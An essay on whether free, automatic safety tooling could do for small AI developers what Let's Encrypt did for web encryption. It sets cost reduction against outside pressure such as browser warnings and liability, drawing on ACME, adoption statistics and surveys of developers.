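# Making safety measures free and automatic for small AI developers

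## Small AI developers and what safety measures cost them

A small AI developer is a person or organisation that trains, adapts or deploys AI models without dedicated safety staff. Large laboratories pay teams to test and guard their models, but a hobbyist or a two-person firm has nobody to hand that work to. Some people hope to solve this by making safety measures free and automatic, as happened with web encryption. Until the mid-2010s most websites sent their pages unencrypted, partly because HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, required site owners to buy, install and renew a file called a certificate so that browsers would trust the connection. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened in 2015, began giving certificates away and automating their renewal, and encryption is now normal on the web. Whether safety practices could spread among small AI developers in the same way depends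 on what those practices cost them today, and on whether cost is what holds them back.

### Model makers, fine-tuners and application builders

A model maker trains its own model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to attract commercial suppliers. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

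A fine-tuner takes someone else's released model, trains it further on new data, and republishes the result. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and modify AI models on their own computers. A member posted a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM along with a new training method, but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members lent computing power, and the forum ended up with versions of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size).

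An application builder makes a product on top of an existing model, usually one that a company such as OpenAI hosts and rents out. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build such products. One was a designer working on a creative writing assistant at an organisation of fewer than five people. She kept a huge spreadsheet of prompts and characters, and scored each line on whether it would sound like a real person if she spoke it aloud.

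### Evaluations, content filters and weight protection

Her spreadsheet was an evaluation, or "eval", which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model a set of prompts, and the answers are graded by a person, by a second model or against an answer key. One eval might test whether the model can write code that breaks into a computer, and another whether it will do so for anyone who asks. Van der Maden and colleagues also distinguish tests of the model alone from tests of the whole product, including its instructions, documents and interface. A product can fail its tests even if the model it is built on passed its own.

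A content filter, or guardrail, is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. The filter is often a small model that classifies text as permitted or forbidden. It sometimes catches permitted text and misses forbidden text, and it works only in deployments that run it.

Weight protection means storing and serving a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that outsiders cannot steal, alter or use them without permission. It is needed because anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Typical methods are encrypted storage, limits on who can open the file, and a digital signature that reveals tampering.

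A model maker that keeps its weights private can use all of these measures. A fine-tuner who publishes weights can no longer keep them secret, but can sign them so that downloaders can check that the file is genuine. It can also bundle a filter with the model but cannot make anyone switch it on, so only evaluation fully applies. An application builder on a hosted model never holds the weights and may already have a filter. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on child safety, notes that closed providers run safety classifiers on both inputs and outputs. The builder still has to test its own product and enforce its own rules. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), an interview study of people who build such applications, mentions clients who prohibited naming a competitor's products, a rule that a provider's general filter does not cover.

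### What "cost" includes

Safety measures can demand more of a developer than money. For example, a two-person company that fine-tunes an open model to answer tenants' questions for letting agents may want to test the model before each release and filter its conversations. Even a free tool that plugs into the software the company already uses could place other demands on it.

| Cost | What the company faces now | What the free tool changes |
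|---|---|---|
| Price | Fees for the test suite and the filter | Removes it |
| Set-up time | Days spent connecting both to the model | Removes most of it |
| Skill | Choosing tests, reading results, deciding what to fix | Leaves most of it |
| Running cost | Computing for every test and every filtered message; a delay before each answer | Leaves it, unless someone else pays for the computing; the delay stays anyway |
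| Upkeep | New tests after every change, updates to the filter | Automates the reruns and updates, leaves the repairs |
| Attention | Remembering to test at all, then reading the report | Removes the remembering, leaves the reading |

The interviews suggest that much of the burden of a safety measure is friction, meaning the time, skill and attention it takes. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams often could not act on their test results because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. None of the 19 ran comprehensive public benchmarks on a live product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless". Twelve relied on "vibe checks", informal sessions of trying things out. A free test suite would give the letting company more results, but its two founders would still have to diagnose the failures.

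Keeping a fine-tuned model safe takes a company more work than it might expect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on training two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with two ordinary sets of instructions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. Even this harmless material made the models less safe and their test results less consistent. The company therefore cannot rely on the scores that the original model's maker published, and one test after one training run is weak evidence of safety. The builders in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* described the cycle of collecting cases, changing prompts and testing again as endless. They mostly relied on intuition for small changes because formal tests were too burdensome to repeat each time.

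Safety measures also require attention, which is easy to overlook because even skilled people can fail to give it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which professional software engineers completed security-relevant tasks with an AI coding assistant. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, including engineers who had explained the relevant dangers in an interview minutes earlier. The parallel is loose because these were coding tasks rather than decisions about releasing a model, but the finding is a good argument for making safety measures automatic, since a measure that runs by default does not depend on anyone remembering it.

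The table omits a legal obstacle that no free tool can remove for small developers. In the United States, it is illegal to generate sexual images of children even as a test. Kale and colleagues explain that developers therefore either test stand-in concepts or skip the subject.

### Why small developers matter now

Small developers can build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these are now only months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

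The gap in hacking skills is wider. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. There is some reason to distrust the smaller figures. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. This may mean that some open models do better on questions their makers could see.

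Even a model half a year behind the frontier can do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers who fine-tune an open model also cannot count on inheriting safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, a series of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them.

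Nobody seems to have counted the people who publish adapted models, but counts of models exist. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists 3,192,960 in its *Models* catalogue. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered 1.86 million. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of development fell from about 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, and attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and to scattered groups with no clear home country. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models.

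Most of these models are weak or narrow, which is the best argument for not asking their makers to adopt safety measures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open language models and found that those under 10 billion parameters drew roughly three quarters of the downloads. The leaders in Raschka's comparison are far larger. A typical adaptation in the Hugging Face catalogue is Qwen3.5-4B-3D-Coder, which has 4 billion parameters and about 7,000 downloads. Testing a Māori speech model for knowledge of biological weapons would not make anyone safer. If the benefit per developer is this small, even a cheap measure could cost more than it is worth when applied to three million models.

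That argument holds for the typical model, but not for every model in the catalogue. What counts as weak also changes over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best performance of any model within a year or less. Downloads are also very uneven. An account called DavidAU offers an adaptation of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, labelled "uncensored" to advertise its lack of restrictions. The catalogue shows 1.73 million downloads for the adaptation and 7.52 million for the original. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems inflate such numbers, but a few popular adaptations may still matter more than the millions of others combined.

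### What small developers have, and what they want

Evidence on resources comes mostly from surveys that mix small developers with large ones. Mozilla published answers from 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models. The most common was computing and infrastructure costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%), maintenance (24%), complicated deployment (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). Trouble evaluating or comparing models affected 18%. Developers who had given up on open models named cost and compliance about as often as those who had stayed, but they named operational troubles more often. Operational troubles therefore seem to explain more than cost does for this group, although the question was about using open models at all and only touched on safety.

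*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI for a living. Their awareness of responsible AI has grown over the years, and more teams use toolkits and guidelines. They still lack training, tools that fit their particular product, and support from their organisations, a source of help that hobbyists don't have.

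Lee and colleagues give the fullest account of what hobbyists want, based on r/LocalLLaMA discussions between March 2023 and January 2025. Members wanted control over their systems, privacy and low running costs. One worked on a therapy application and had to keep patients' data on local machines. Another estimated that a job costing $20 in electricity at home would cost $400 from the cheapest hosted provider. Many also disliked safety filters, and compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They saw little risk in misuse because they believed bad actors would exist whatever anyone released.

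The same hobbyists cared a good deal about testing. When volunteers posted compressed models without quality measurements, others asked for them, and some members tested models at several levels of compression and pooled the results. These tests were for quality, and we can only guess how far that interest would extend to safety. Still, many hobbyists would probably accept a free evaluation but refuse a free filter, so a single take-up rate (the share of people offered a safety measure who use it) would hide the difference between the two.

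Model documentation is a small test of whether developers adopt a safety measure that costs no money. Hugging Face gives every model a page, called a model card, where its developer can describe training data and known risks. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a count of 159,000 models, in which developers disclosed the training data for 14% and mentioned bias for 18%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text over successive generations of derived models. Writing a card still takes time and thought, and developers keep their access to the site even if they leave the card nearly blank.

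There are three competing explanations for this behaviour. The cost view is that cost and effort are the main obstacle, and that most small developers would use safety measures that were free and on by default. The pressure view is that developers adopt safety measures only under outside pressure, meaning that a platform, customer, insurer or law imposes a cost or loss of access on those who do not. The judgement view is that AI safety takes judgement about a particular model and its use, which nobody can supply ready-made, and that presenting a tool as a substitute creates false assurance, the belief that a system is safe merely because a measure is present.

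## The case for removing cost and effort

The people who built Let's Encrypt believed that cost and effort kept websites from using encryption, and the history of their service is the best evidence for that view. In the *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs the service, co-founder Eric Rescorla calls it obvious that "people are only going to turn on encryption if it's cheap and easy". Certificates therefore had to be cheap and easy to get too, and ideally free. In Rescorla's view, site owners then had no real excuse for leaving encryption off.

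*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), the founders' account of the project, describes common complaints when they began that the certificate system was too hard for server operators to use and that it wasn't secure. The founders focused on making it easier to use because they thought the difficulty explained why so few sites used HTTPS. They acknowledge that they have improved the certificate system's security only indirectly.

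### Getting a certificate in 2015

A website gets its certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site. In mid-2015 the five largest authorities that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for one domain. GoDaddy was the cheapest at $69 and Symantec the most expensive at $399. A "wildcard" certificate, which covers all of a site's subdomains, averaged $766. These prices reflected little difference in the product, since browsers treated basic certificates from every authority alike. Sellers bundled certificates with vulnerability scans and warranties, which made comparison harder, and Symantec charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate with a more modern type of key.

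The buyer then had to generate a cryptographic key, write a formal request, follow the authority's instructions for proving control of the domain, and wait, sometimes for days. Even when the certificate arrived at once, administrators often needed over an hour to install it, according to usability research that Aas and colleagues cite. Many blindly followed a tutorial. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly. About 13% were configured so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site at all.

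Owners had to repeat the whole process when the certificate expired, usually after about a year, and about 20% of certificates lapsed at that point. A lapsed certificate can trigger a browser warning, so an owner who had paid and done the work could end up worse off than one who had never got a certificate.

Price was probably not the only obstacle to encrypting the web. From 2011 a certificate authority called StartCom gave certificates away for non-commercial use, yet most of the web stayed unencrypted. StartCom did charge for cancelling a certificate, and the Heartbleed bug later forced many sites to cancel theirs. Other authorities had automated some of the work, but Aas and colleagues stress that nobody before them had combined free certificates and automation in one service.

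### How ACME issues and renews a certificate

Let's Encrypt replaced the manual steps with a protocol named ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). It lets a program on the website's server, the "client", deal directly with the authority's computers. Getting a certificate works like this:

1. The client registers with Let's Encrypt and supplies a public key, which Let's Encrypt uses to check the signatures on the client's later messages.
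2. The client orders a certificate and lists the domain names that it should cover.
3. For each name, Let's Encrypt generates a random token and sends it with a list of "challenges", the tests by which the client can prove control.
4. In the commonest challenge, the client puts a file containing the token at a fixed location on the website and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt tries to fetch the file. If the right token comes back, the client evidently controls the site, since a stranger could not normally have put the file there.
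6. The client sends a signing request containing the public key that the site will use, and Let's Encrypt returns the certificate.

An ACME client renews a certificate by ordering a new one before the old one expires, using the same procedure as for the first. Nobody has to log in or pay. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, clients completed 266 million challenges, 86% with the file method and 13% by placing the token in the site's records in DNS, the public directory that links domain names to machines.

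A certificate is no use until the server is set up to present it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, therefore wrote a client called Certbot that also configures common web servers, tests the result, and undoes its changes if the test fails. The founders of Let's Encrypt automated their own side too, so staff cannot issue a certificate by hand or make an exception. This avoids a frequent source of errors at older authorities.

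All this works because Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is. A computer can do this by checking whether a file is in the right place, and the test is the same for every applicant. Other authorities also sold certificates for which their staff examined company registration papers. The founders of Let's Encrypt left those out because nobody could fully automate the checks, and because research had found that website visitors did not notice the difference.

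Automation also caused failures. In 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén found that one type of challenge let attackers on shared servers obtain certificates for sites they did not control. Let's Encrypt immediately disabled that challenge type. In January 2022 an error in the validation process forced Let's Encrypt to revoke about two million certificates. In response, ISRG developed an extension to ACME that lets an authority tell clients to renew early. A mistake in a central service can affect millions of sites at once, but the service can also deliver the repair to all of them at once if their software supports it.

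### Why the certificates expire after 90 days

Let's Encrypt made its certificates last 90 days, while other authorities sold certificates that lasted a year or more. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* describes this as a compromise, short enough to strongly encourage automation but long enough that people could still renew by hand if they had to. Few administrators want to repeat an hour of fiddly work every quarter, but the interval doesn't matter if a working client renews the certificate automatically. Although Let's Encrypt is famous for removing friction, it deliberately kept a little in manual renewal to push people towards automation. Short lifetimes also limit the damage if someone steals a site's key.

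The push seems to have worked. In early 2019, Aas and colleagues found that only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the previous certificate had expired. Among the million most popular sites, 2.2% of those with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites. The 2.9% isn't directly comparable to the old lapse rate of 20%, because it leaves out sites that never renewed.

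*No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2017), a Dutch study of the first year, followed each domain name from its first certificate and estimated that only just over 70% still had unbroken coverage after a year. Most of the losses came at the early renewals, and losses slowed after about 270 days, which suggests that automation kept running once it had worked the first few times. Some of the lost names belonged to sites that had closed and others to owners whose automation had failed, but the data don't show how many were in each group.

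Let's Encrypt plans to shorten its default certificate lifetime to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect in March 2029. ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises against manual renewal. It also says that, for many users, proving control of the domain is still the hardest part to automate, because the client needs live access to the web server or the DNS records. ISRG has been working on a way to prove control using a DNS record that the owner sets only once.

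### Free and automatic depend on each other

Aas and colleagues argue that automation is much less useful if certificates cost money, and that a free certificate authority needs automation. An organisation that gives away millions of certificates cannot pay a person to look at each one. People also make mistakes and fall for tricks, which is a serious risk for an authority with a small budget.

Charging for certificates also makes them harder to automate. A hosting company that wants to encrypt every customer's site can write a script to request the certificates, but at $178 each, or even $5, it would also have to decide who pays and collect the money. The founders thought most hosts would have found that difficult or impossible. Even for someone with a single site, automatic renewal fails when the credit card expires. If the certificate is free, the owner can set up the client once and leave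 it to run.

Providing free certificates costs little. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, expected to spend about $3.3 million in 2019, and in January of that year its certificates covered 155 million active domain names. That is roughly two cents per name, while the average price at the big certificate authorities in 2015 was more than 8,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because ISRG's budget leaves out donated services and hosting, and a commercial price has to cover sales staff and profit. Even after a tenfold correction, the commercial price would be more than 800 times as high.

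The cost per name has also kept falling. Let's Encrypt (2016) expected to spend about $2.0 million that year, when Aertsen and colleagues counted 10.4 million certified names, or about 19 cents per name. By late 2025 the service covered 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*). ISRG's total spending is now larger, but it also pays for other projects. A Let's Encrypt (2025) presentation at the software conference FOSDEM put ISRG's annual budget at $6.7 million, and ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* lists expenses of $7.93 million for 2024. Let's Encrypt took 50.8% of ISRG's spending in the first ten months of 2025, before any share of administration and fundraising. That share of the two totals is $3.4 million to $4.0 million, or about half a cent per website. The number of engineers running the service and writing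 its software rose from nine in 2019 to twelve in 2025, while the number of sites grew about fivefold.

Free certificates still have to be funded. Technology companies paid for almost everything at the start, and corporate sponsors still provided 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018. In 2025 the funding was more varied, with 40% from sponsorships, 24% from grants and 23% from contributions. In its ten-year retrospective, ISRG (2025) warns that the service's success could weaken its support, because people may stop funding something they never have to think about.

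Low running costs would have achieved little if visitors had needed new software. Browsers trust only authorities on their approved lists, and a newly approved one can take years to reach most phones. ISRG considered buying an established authority's trusted "root", at an estimated $1 million to $8 million. In October 2014 it instead signed an agreement with IdenTrust, which browsers already trusted, to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates. The certificates therefore worked in nearly every browser from the first day, whereas DANE, an earlier free scheme, needed browsers to change first.

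### Hosting companies took over the effort

Most website owners rent space from a hosting company, which decides whether their site can use HTTPS. Before Let's Encrypt, many hosts offered no encryption or told customers to upload their own certificate, which was too hard for people who had chosen a host because they weren't technical. By 2019, about 200 hosting providers, including Squarespace, WordPress.com and OVH, had built Let's Encrypt into their services. A plugin for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts use to manage websites, had requested the certificates for about half of all Let's Encrypt domains.

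*How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016), a thesis that preceded the Dutch study, helps explain why hosts mattered so much. It divides the cost of HTTPS into purchase, deployment and complexity, and examines which parts Let's Encrypt had removed. The table uses the same division and adds a column for customers of a host that handles everything.

| Cost to the site owner | Buying a certificate by hand | Running an ACME client | Using a host with certificates built in |
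|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $178 a year on average | None | None |
| First installation | Often over an hour | Setting up the client | None |
| Renewal | Most of the work again, every year or so | Updating the client's software | None |
| Learning how it works | Needed | Still needed | None |
| Forgetting to renew | About 20% of certificates lapsed | Unlikely while the client works | Passes to the host |

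Free certificates removed the need to pay, and the ACME protocol automated renewal, which prevented most lapses caused by forgetting. Site owners still had to learn how certificates work and install the first one, which is the part that defeats someone who has never configured a server. A hosting company's engineers can do that work once for a hundred thousand customers. Much of Let's Encrypt's success therefore came from shifting the work to hosts, who found it worthwhile because the certificates were free.

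Hosts were responsible for only part of Let's Encrypt's adoption. Aas and colleagues found that the largest providers that turn on certificates for every customer held only 34% of Let's Encrypt names. Unified Layer, the company behind the hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator, had 27%, and Squarespace came next with under 4%. On the networks of Amazon, OVH and Hetzner, Let's Encrypt covered around 60% of HTTPS domains, and customers used certificates from a variety of authorities.

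The 34% figure is a minimum, because smaller hosts also switch certificates on for everyone. Still, many owners and administrators apparently chose the free certificate themselves, as the cost view predicts. Browsers were also starting to mark unencrypted sites as insecure in these years, so price was not the only reason. Aas writes of the growth in encryption that "we can't claim all the credit".

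### Who took up the offer first

Cost should weigh most on small sites, so if it has held back encryption, a free service should reach them in particular. Aertsen and colleagues tested this with public logs of every certificate that Let's Encrypt, which is free, issued between September 2015 and September 2016. Of the certified domains, 98% were outside the million most popular sites. Within the hosting business, more than 90% of use came from shared hosting, the cheapest kind, where many customers' sites sit on one machine. Shared hosting has thin profit margins, and the researchers had considered it the least likely place for encryption to spread.

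Three companies accounted for 47% of the certified domains. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, had 22%, OVH had 19% and the shop-building service Shopify had 6%. About 9,000 organisations had five certified domains or fewer. In the Netherlands, where the researchers had registration dates, the typical domain was more than two years old when it got its first Let's Encrypt certificate, so the service was evidently reaching existing sites as well as new ones.

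The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all domains lie outside the top million. Aertsen's thesis found higher adoption rates among popular domains. After the first year, 19% of the thousand most popular domains and 6% of the top million had at least one Let's Encrypt certificate, compared with about 2% of all domains. Big organisations were quicker to try the free service, often on a minor subdomain, but removing the price also brought encryption to many small sites.

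By 2019 Let's Encrypt had become more clearly a service for smaller sites. It supplied certificates to 5% of the HTTPS sites in the top thousand and 35% of those in the top million. For some of these sites it only replaced a paid certificate. Aas and colleagues found that 75% of 94,000 consistently popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had HTTPS through another authority. But they report that most adopters overall were new to HTTPS, and those are the cases that support the cost view.

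The number of certificates issued is also higher than the number in use. When the Dutch researchers scanned 25,000 names with recent certificates, 63% were serving the Let's Encrypt certificate to visitors. Another 11% were serving one from a different authority, and most of the rest had no working address or no encryption. The true rate of use is probably higher, since some certificates protect email or internal systems that the scan could not detect. Sign-up counts for a free safety tool are likely to exceed its actual use in a similar way.

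### The same argument for AI safety

J. Alex Halderman, another co-founder, credits Let's Encrypt with making "a safer web the default condition" and recommends it as a model for all critical digital infrastructure. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It is the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024.

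One argument for removing cost and effort is that safety tools are hard to combine. The tools are new and multiplying quickly, many duplicate one another, and they often don't work together. A developer who wants to use several must spend time connecting them, which makes safety more expensive. This burden falls mainly on people who build with open models, because they cannot count on a provider's filters. New uses and risks also keep appearing, so developers have to keep revising even a set of tools that works.

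The participants mapped the available tools against different kinds of harm, and what they found resembles the certificate market in 2015. Datasets for making models safer sort harmful content into different categories, so combining two of them may require relabeling the examples. There are many safety benchmarks but little agreement on which to use, and people who use a model but didn't build it can find the benchmarks hard to obtain or run. Most filters handle English text in chatbots. Tools for detecting known images of child abuse were built for social media, and using them often requires permission from their owners. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project to build shared open-source safety tools.

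François and colleagues conclude that regulation can enforce standards but that "reducing barriers to implementing technical safety interventions can be another powerful lever". This claim is more modest than the cost view. They also call it essential to give developers incentives and constraints, and they say that without stable regulation, developers often adopt safety measures because they fear for their reputation. The convening gathered informed opinions from people who build and study these systems, but it did not measure what would happen if the barriers fell. The cost view of HTTPS, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of certificates as evidence.

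The parallel is most convincing on standardisation. The two-person company whose model answers tenants' questions for letting agents could add a new test suite or filter without days of programming if they all connected to models in the same way, as ACME clients do to certificate authorities. A platform that hosts the company's model could also make the connection for all its customers, as Squarespace did with certificates. The cost view is attractive because neither step requires the founders to care more about safety than they do now.

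However, a shared connection does not guarantee that the tool it connects to is any good. François and colleagues cite research that found many tools in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools relied on faulty or discredited methods. Easier adoption would spread these tools too. ACME could avoid this problem because everyone agreed on what its test should establish. The convening's participants doubted that AI safety has any such universal test, because they thought nobody could assure a system's safety without considering its intended use.

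AI safety measures may also cost more to provide than certificates. Let's Encrypt could serve five times as many sites with three more engineers because issuing one more certificate costs almost nothing. But the computing bills for evaluations and filters grow with use, and two cents a year would not pay for much of either.

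## The case for outside pressure

A small developer might have little reason to use evaluations and filters even if somebody else paid the computing bills, because most of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. Advocates of outside pressure argue that making the tools cheap does nothing to solve this problem.

### Who bears the loss

Disputes over cash machine withdrawals show how much liability can matter. In the United States, the bank had to prove that a complaining customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) describes how banks in those three countries grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security yet had much less fraud. They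 could evidently afford good protection, and liability gave them a reason to provide it.

Anderson takes another example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian pointed out that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. He proposed making the networks that the traffic came from pay for such attacks. The network operators could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the subscription.

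Customers could press developers for safer products by paying more for them, but they often can't tell which products are safer. Anderson illustrates this with the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer no more than the average of $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and only bad cars remain on the market. Similarly, a letting agent who can't tell a well-tested chatbot from an untested one won't pay extra for the testing.

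Anderson also doubted that convenience would solve the problem. He wrote that engineers had often tried to make security "plug-and-play", with mixed success. But he was writing fourteen years before Let's Encrypt, a much better example of convenience than anything he had seen.

### When a free measure is not worth the effort

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley argues that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so, because the effort of following it can outweigh the benefit. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented the attack completely would still waste more time than it saved if each user spent more than one second a day following it. Herley put American phishing losses at about 33 cents per internet user per year, which a minimum-wage worker earns in less than three minutes.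 Banks also refunded most victims, so users themselves gained almost nothing by studying web addresses for signs of fraud.

In Herley's formula, advice does more good than harm only if its cost is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. Anderson's point is that the person deciding bears only some share, s, of that harm. Together the two arguments give a condition for voluntary adoption, where c is the cost of the measure to whoever adopts it:

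c < s × Δp × H

In an invented example, the two-person company whose model answers tenants' questions spends $600 worth of its founders' time a year running a free test suite. The tests reduce the yearly chance of a mistake that would cost tenants $40,000, such as wrong advice about an eviction, by five percentage points. The expected benefit is $2,000 a year, so the tests are well worth running. But if the company would bear only 2% of the loss, through a few cancelled contracts, its own expected benefit is $40, and running the tests loses it $560 a year.

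Outside pressure adds a penalty for skipping a safety measure. In this example, any penalty above $560 a year would make the tests worthwhile for the company. Cutting the cost of the founders' time to less than $40 a year, which is the cost view's remedy, would have the same effect. Herley also favoured asking less of people, so his argument supports the pressure view only where a measure still takes effort even when it is free. Safety tests still take effort because somebody has to read the results and repair the model.

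Unencrypted websites create the same externality, because the harm falls on visitors and the site's owner may never hear about it. On an unencrypted connection, an attacker can read what visitors send or redirect them to a malicious page. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), an announcement by Google's Chrome security team, reports that attackers have taken over people's devices this way.

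### How browsers put pressure on websites

In 2014, Google, which runs the largest search engine and the most popular browser, began shifting some of this burden back to site owners.

| Date | What changed | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine began to rank HTTPS pages slightly higher | Sites that depend on search traffic |
| April 2016 | Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages a visitor's location | Sites with maps or local results |
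| January 2017 | Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number | Shops and sites with accounts |
| October 2017 | The label also appeared when a visitor typed into any unencrypted page | Most sites with a search box or contact form |
| July 2018 | The label appeared on every unencrypted page | All remaining sites |

Other browsers took similar steps. In January 2018, Mozilla announced that new web features in Firefox would generally work only over HTTPS. Chrome announced its main warnings several months ahead, in September 2016 for the January 2017 label and in February 2018 for the July 2018 label. Some site owners probably switched to HTTPS before the warnings appeared, which makes it harder to link changes in adoption to the warning dates.

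The new warning labels also showed customers when a site lacked encryption. Before 2017, visitors had to notice that a padlock was missing.

### What 141,000 popular sites did

The best evidence on timing comes from Aas and colleagues, the founders of Let's Encrypt. They tracked about 141,000 sites that ranked among the million most popular on each of five dates, and counted how many had no encryption. The monthly figures below are calculated from their counts. The first row gives a range because the paper dates the first count to July 2015 in one place and September 2015 in another.

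| Period | Sites without encryption | Average fall per month | Monthly fall as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to January 2016 | 62,142 to 56,280 | 980 to 1,470 | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| January 2016 to February 2017 | 56,280 to 48,511 | 600 | 1.1% |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 to 30,115 | 1,670 | 4.2% |
| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 to 20,362 | 810 | 3.2% |

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, so the second row covers its first full year. Free certificates with automatic renewal were available throughout that year, yet these sites adopted encryption more slowly than before. The pace nearly tripled in the eleven months after Chrome's first warnings. We would expect this pattern if outside pressure drives adoption, and it is hard to explain by cost alone.

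The monthly fall then halved in 2018, even though Chrome extended its label to every unencrypted page that July. This was partly because fewer sites were left to switch. As a share of the remaining sites, the monthly fall in 2018 was still almost three times that of 2016. The owners who held out through 2017 were probably also the least willing to switch or had the hardest sites to convert.

Let's Encrypt does not seem to account for the whole surge of 2017. It gained 10,127 of the tracked sites between February 2017 and January 2018, while the number without encryption fell by 18,396. Comodo, an older certificate authority, gained 5,993, and DigiCert and Amazon together gained several thousand. These are net figures, and some sites only changed supplier. Still, gains by several suppliers at once suggest that something besides one supplier's offer prompted site owners to act.

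There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. First, popular, long-lived sites could mostly afford a certificate at $178 a year, so a free one should have mattered least to them. The cost view is mainly about small sites, which this sample leaves out. Second, some free offers also existed in the earlier period. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of browsing records, notes that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, began offering HTTPS to all its customers in late 2014. Comodo, which supplied many of Cloudflare's certificates, gained 6,281 of the tracked sites in the second half of 2015.

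### Hosts, browsers and the dispute over credit

Hosting companies also adopted encryption in these years. WordPress.com extended it to all its customers' sites in April 2016, and GitHub Pages, a free service for publishing simple websites, offered it for customers' own domain names in May 2018. *How Let's Encrypt Changed Everything*, a commentary on the certificate industry, credits these companies with the decisive change, because encrypted pages became the norm once the hosts of small sites turned on HTTPS by default. But the hosts may also have been responding to pressure. A company with a hundred thousand customers had good reason to act before Chrome labelled their sites "Not secure".

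No study seems to have separated these causes, although Chrome's gradual rollout made one possible. From January to October 2017, Chrome put the label on unencrypted pages with a password box, but usually not on those without one. A researcher could have compared how fast the two kinds of site switched to encryption, and checked whether they had been switching at similar rates before the warnings began. Aertsen's work on the first year of Let's Encrypt measured who took up the certificates rather than what caused them to switch.

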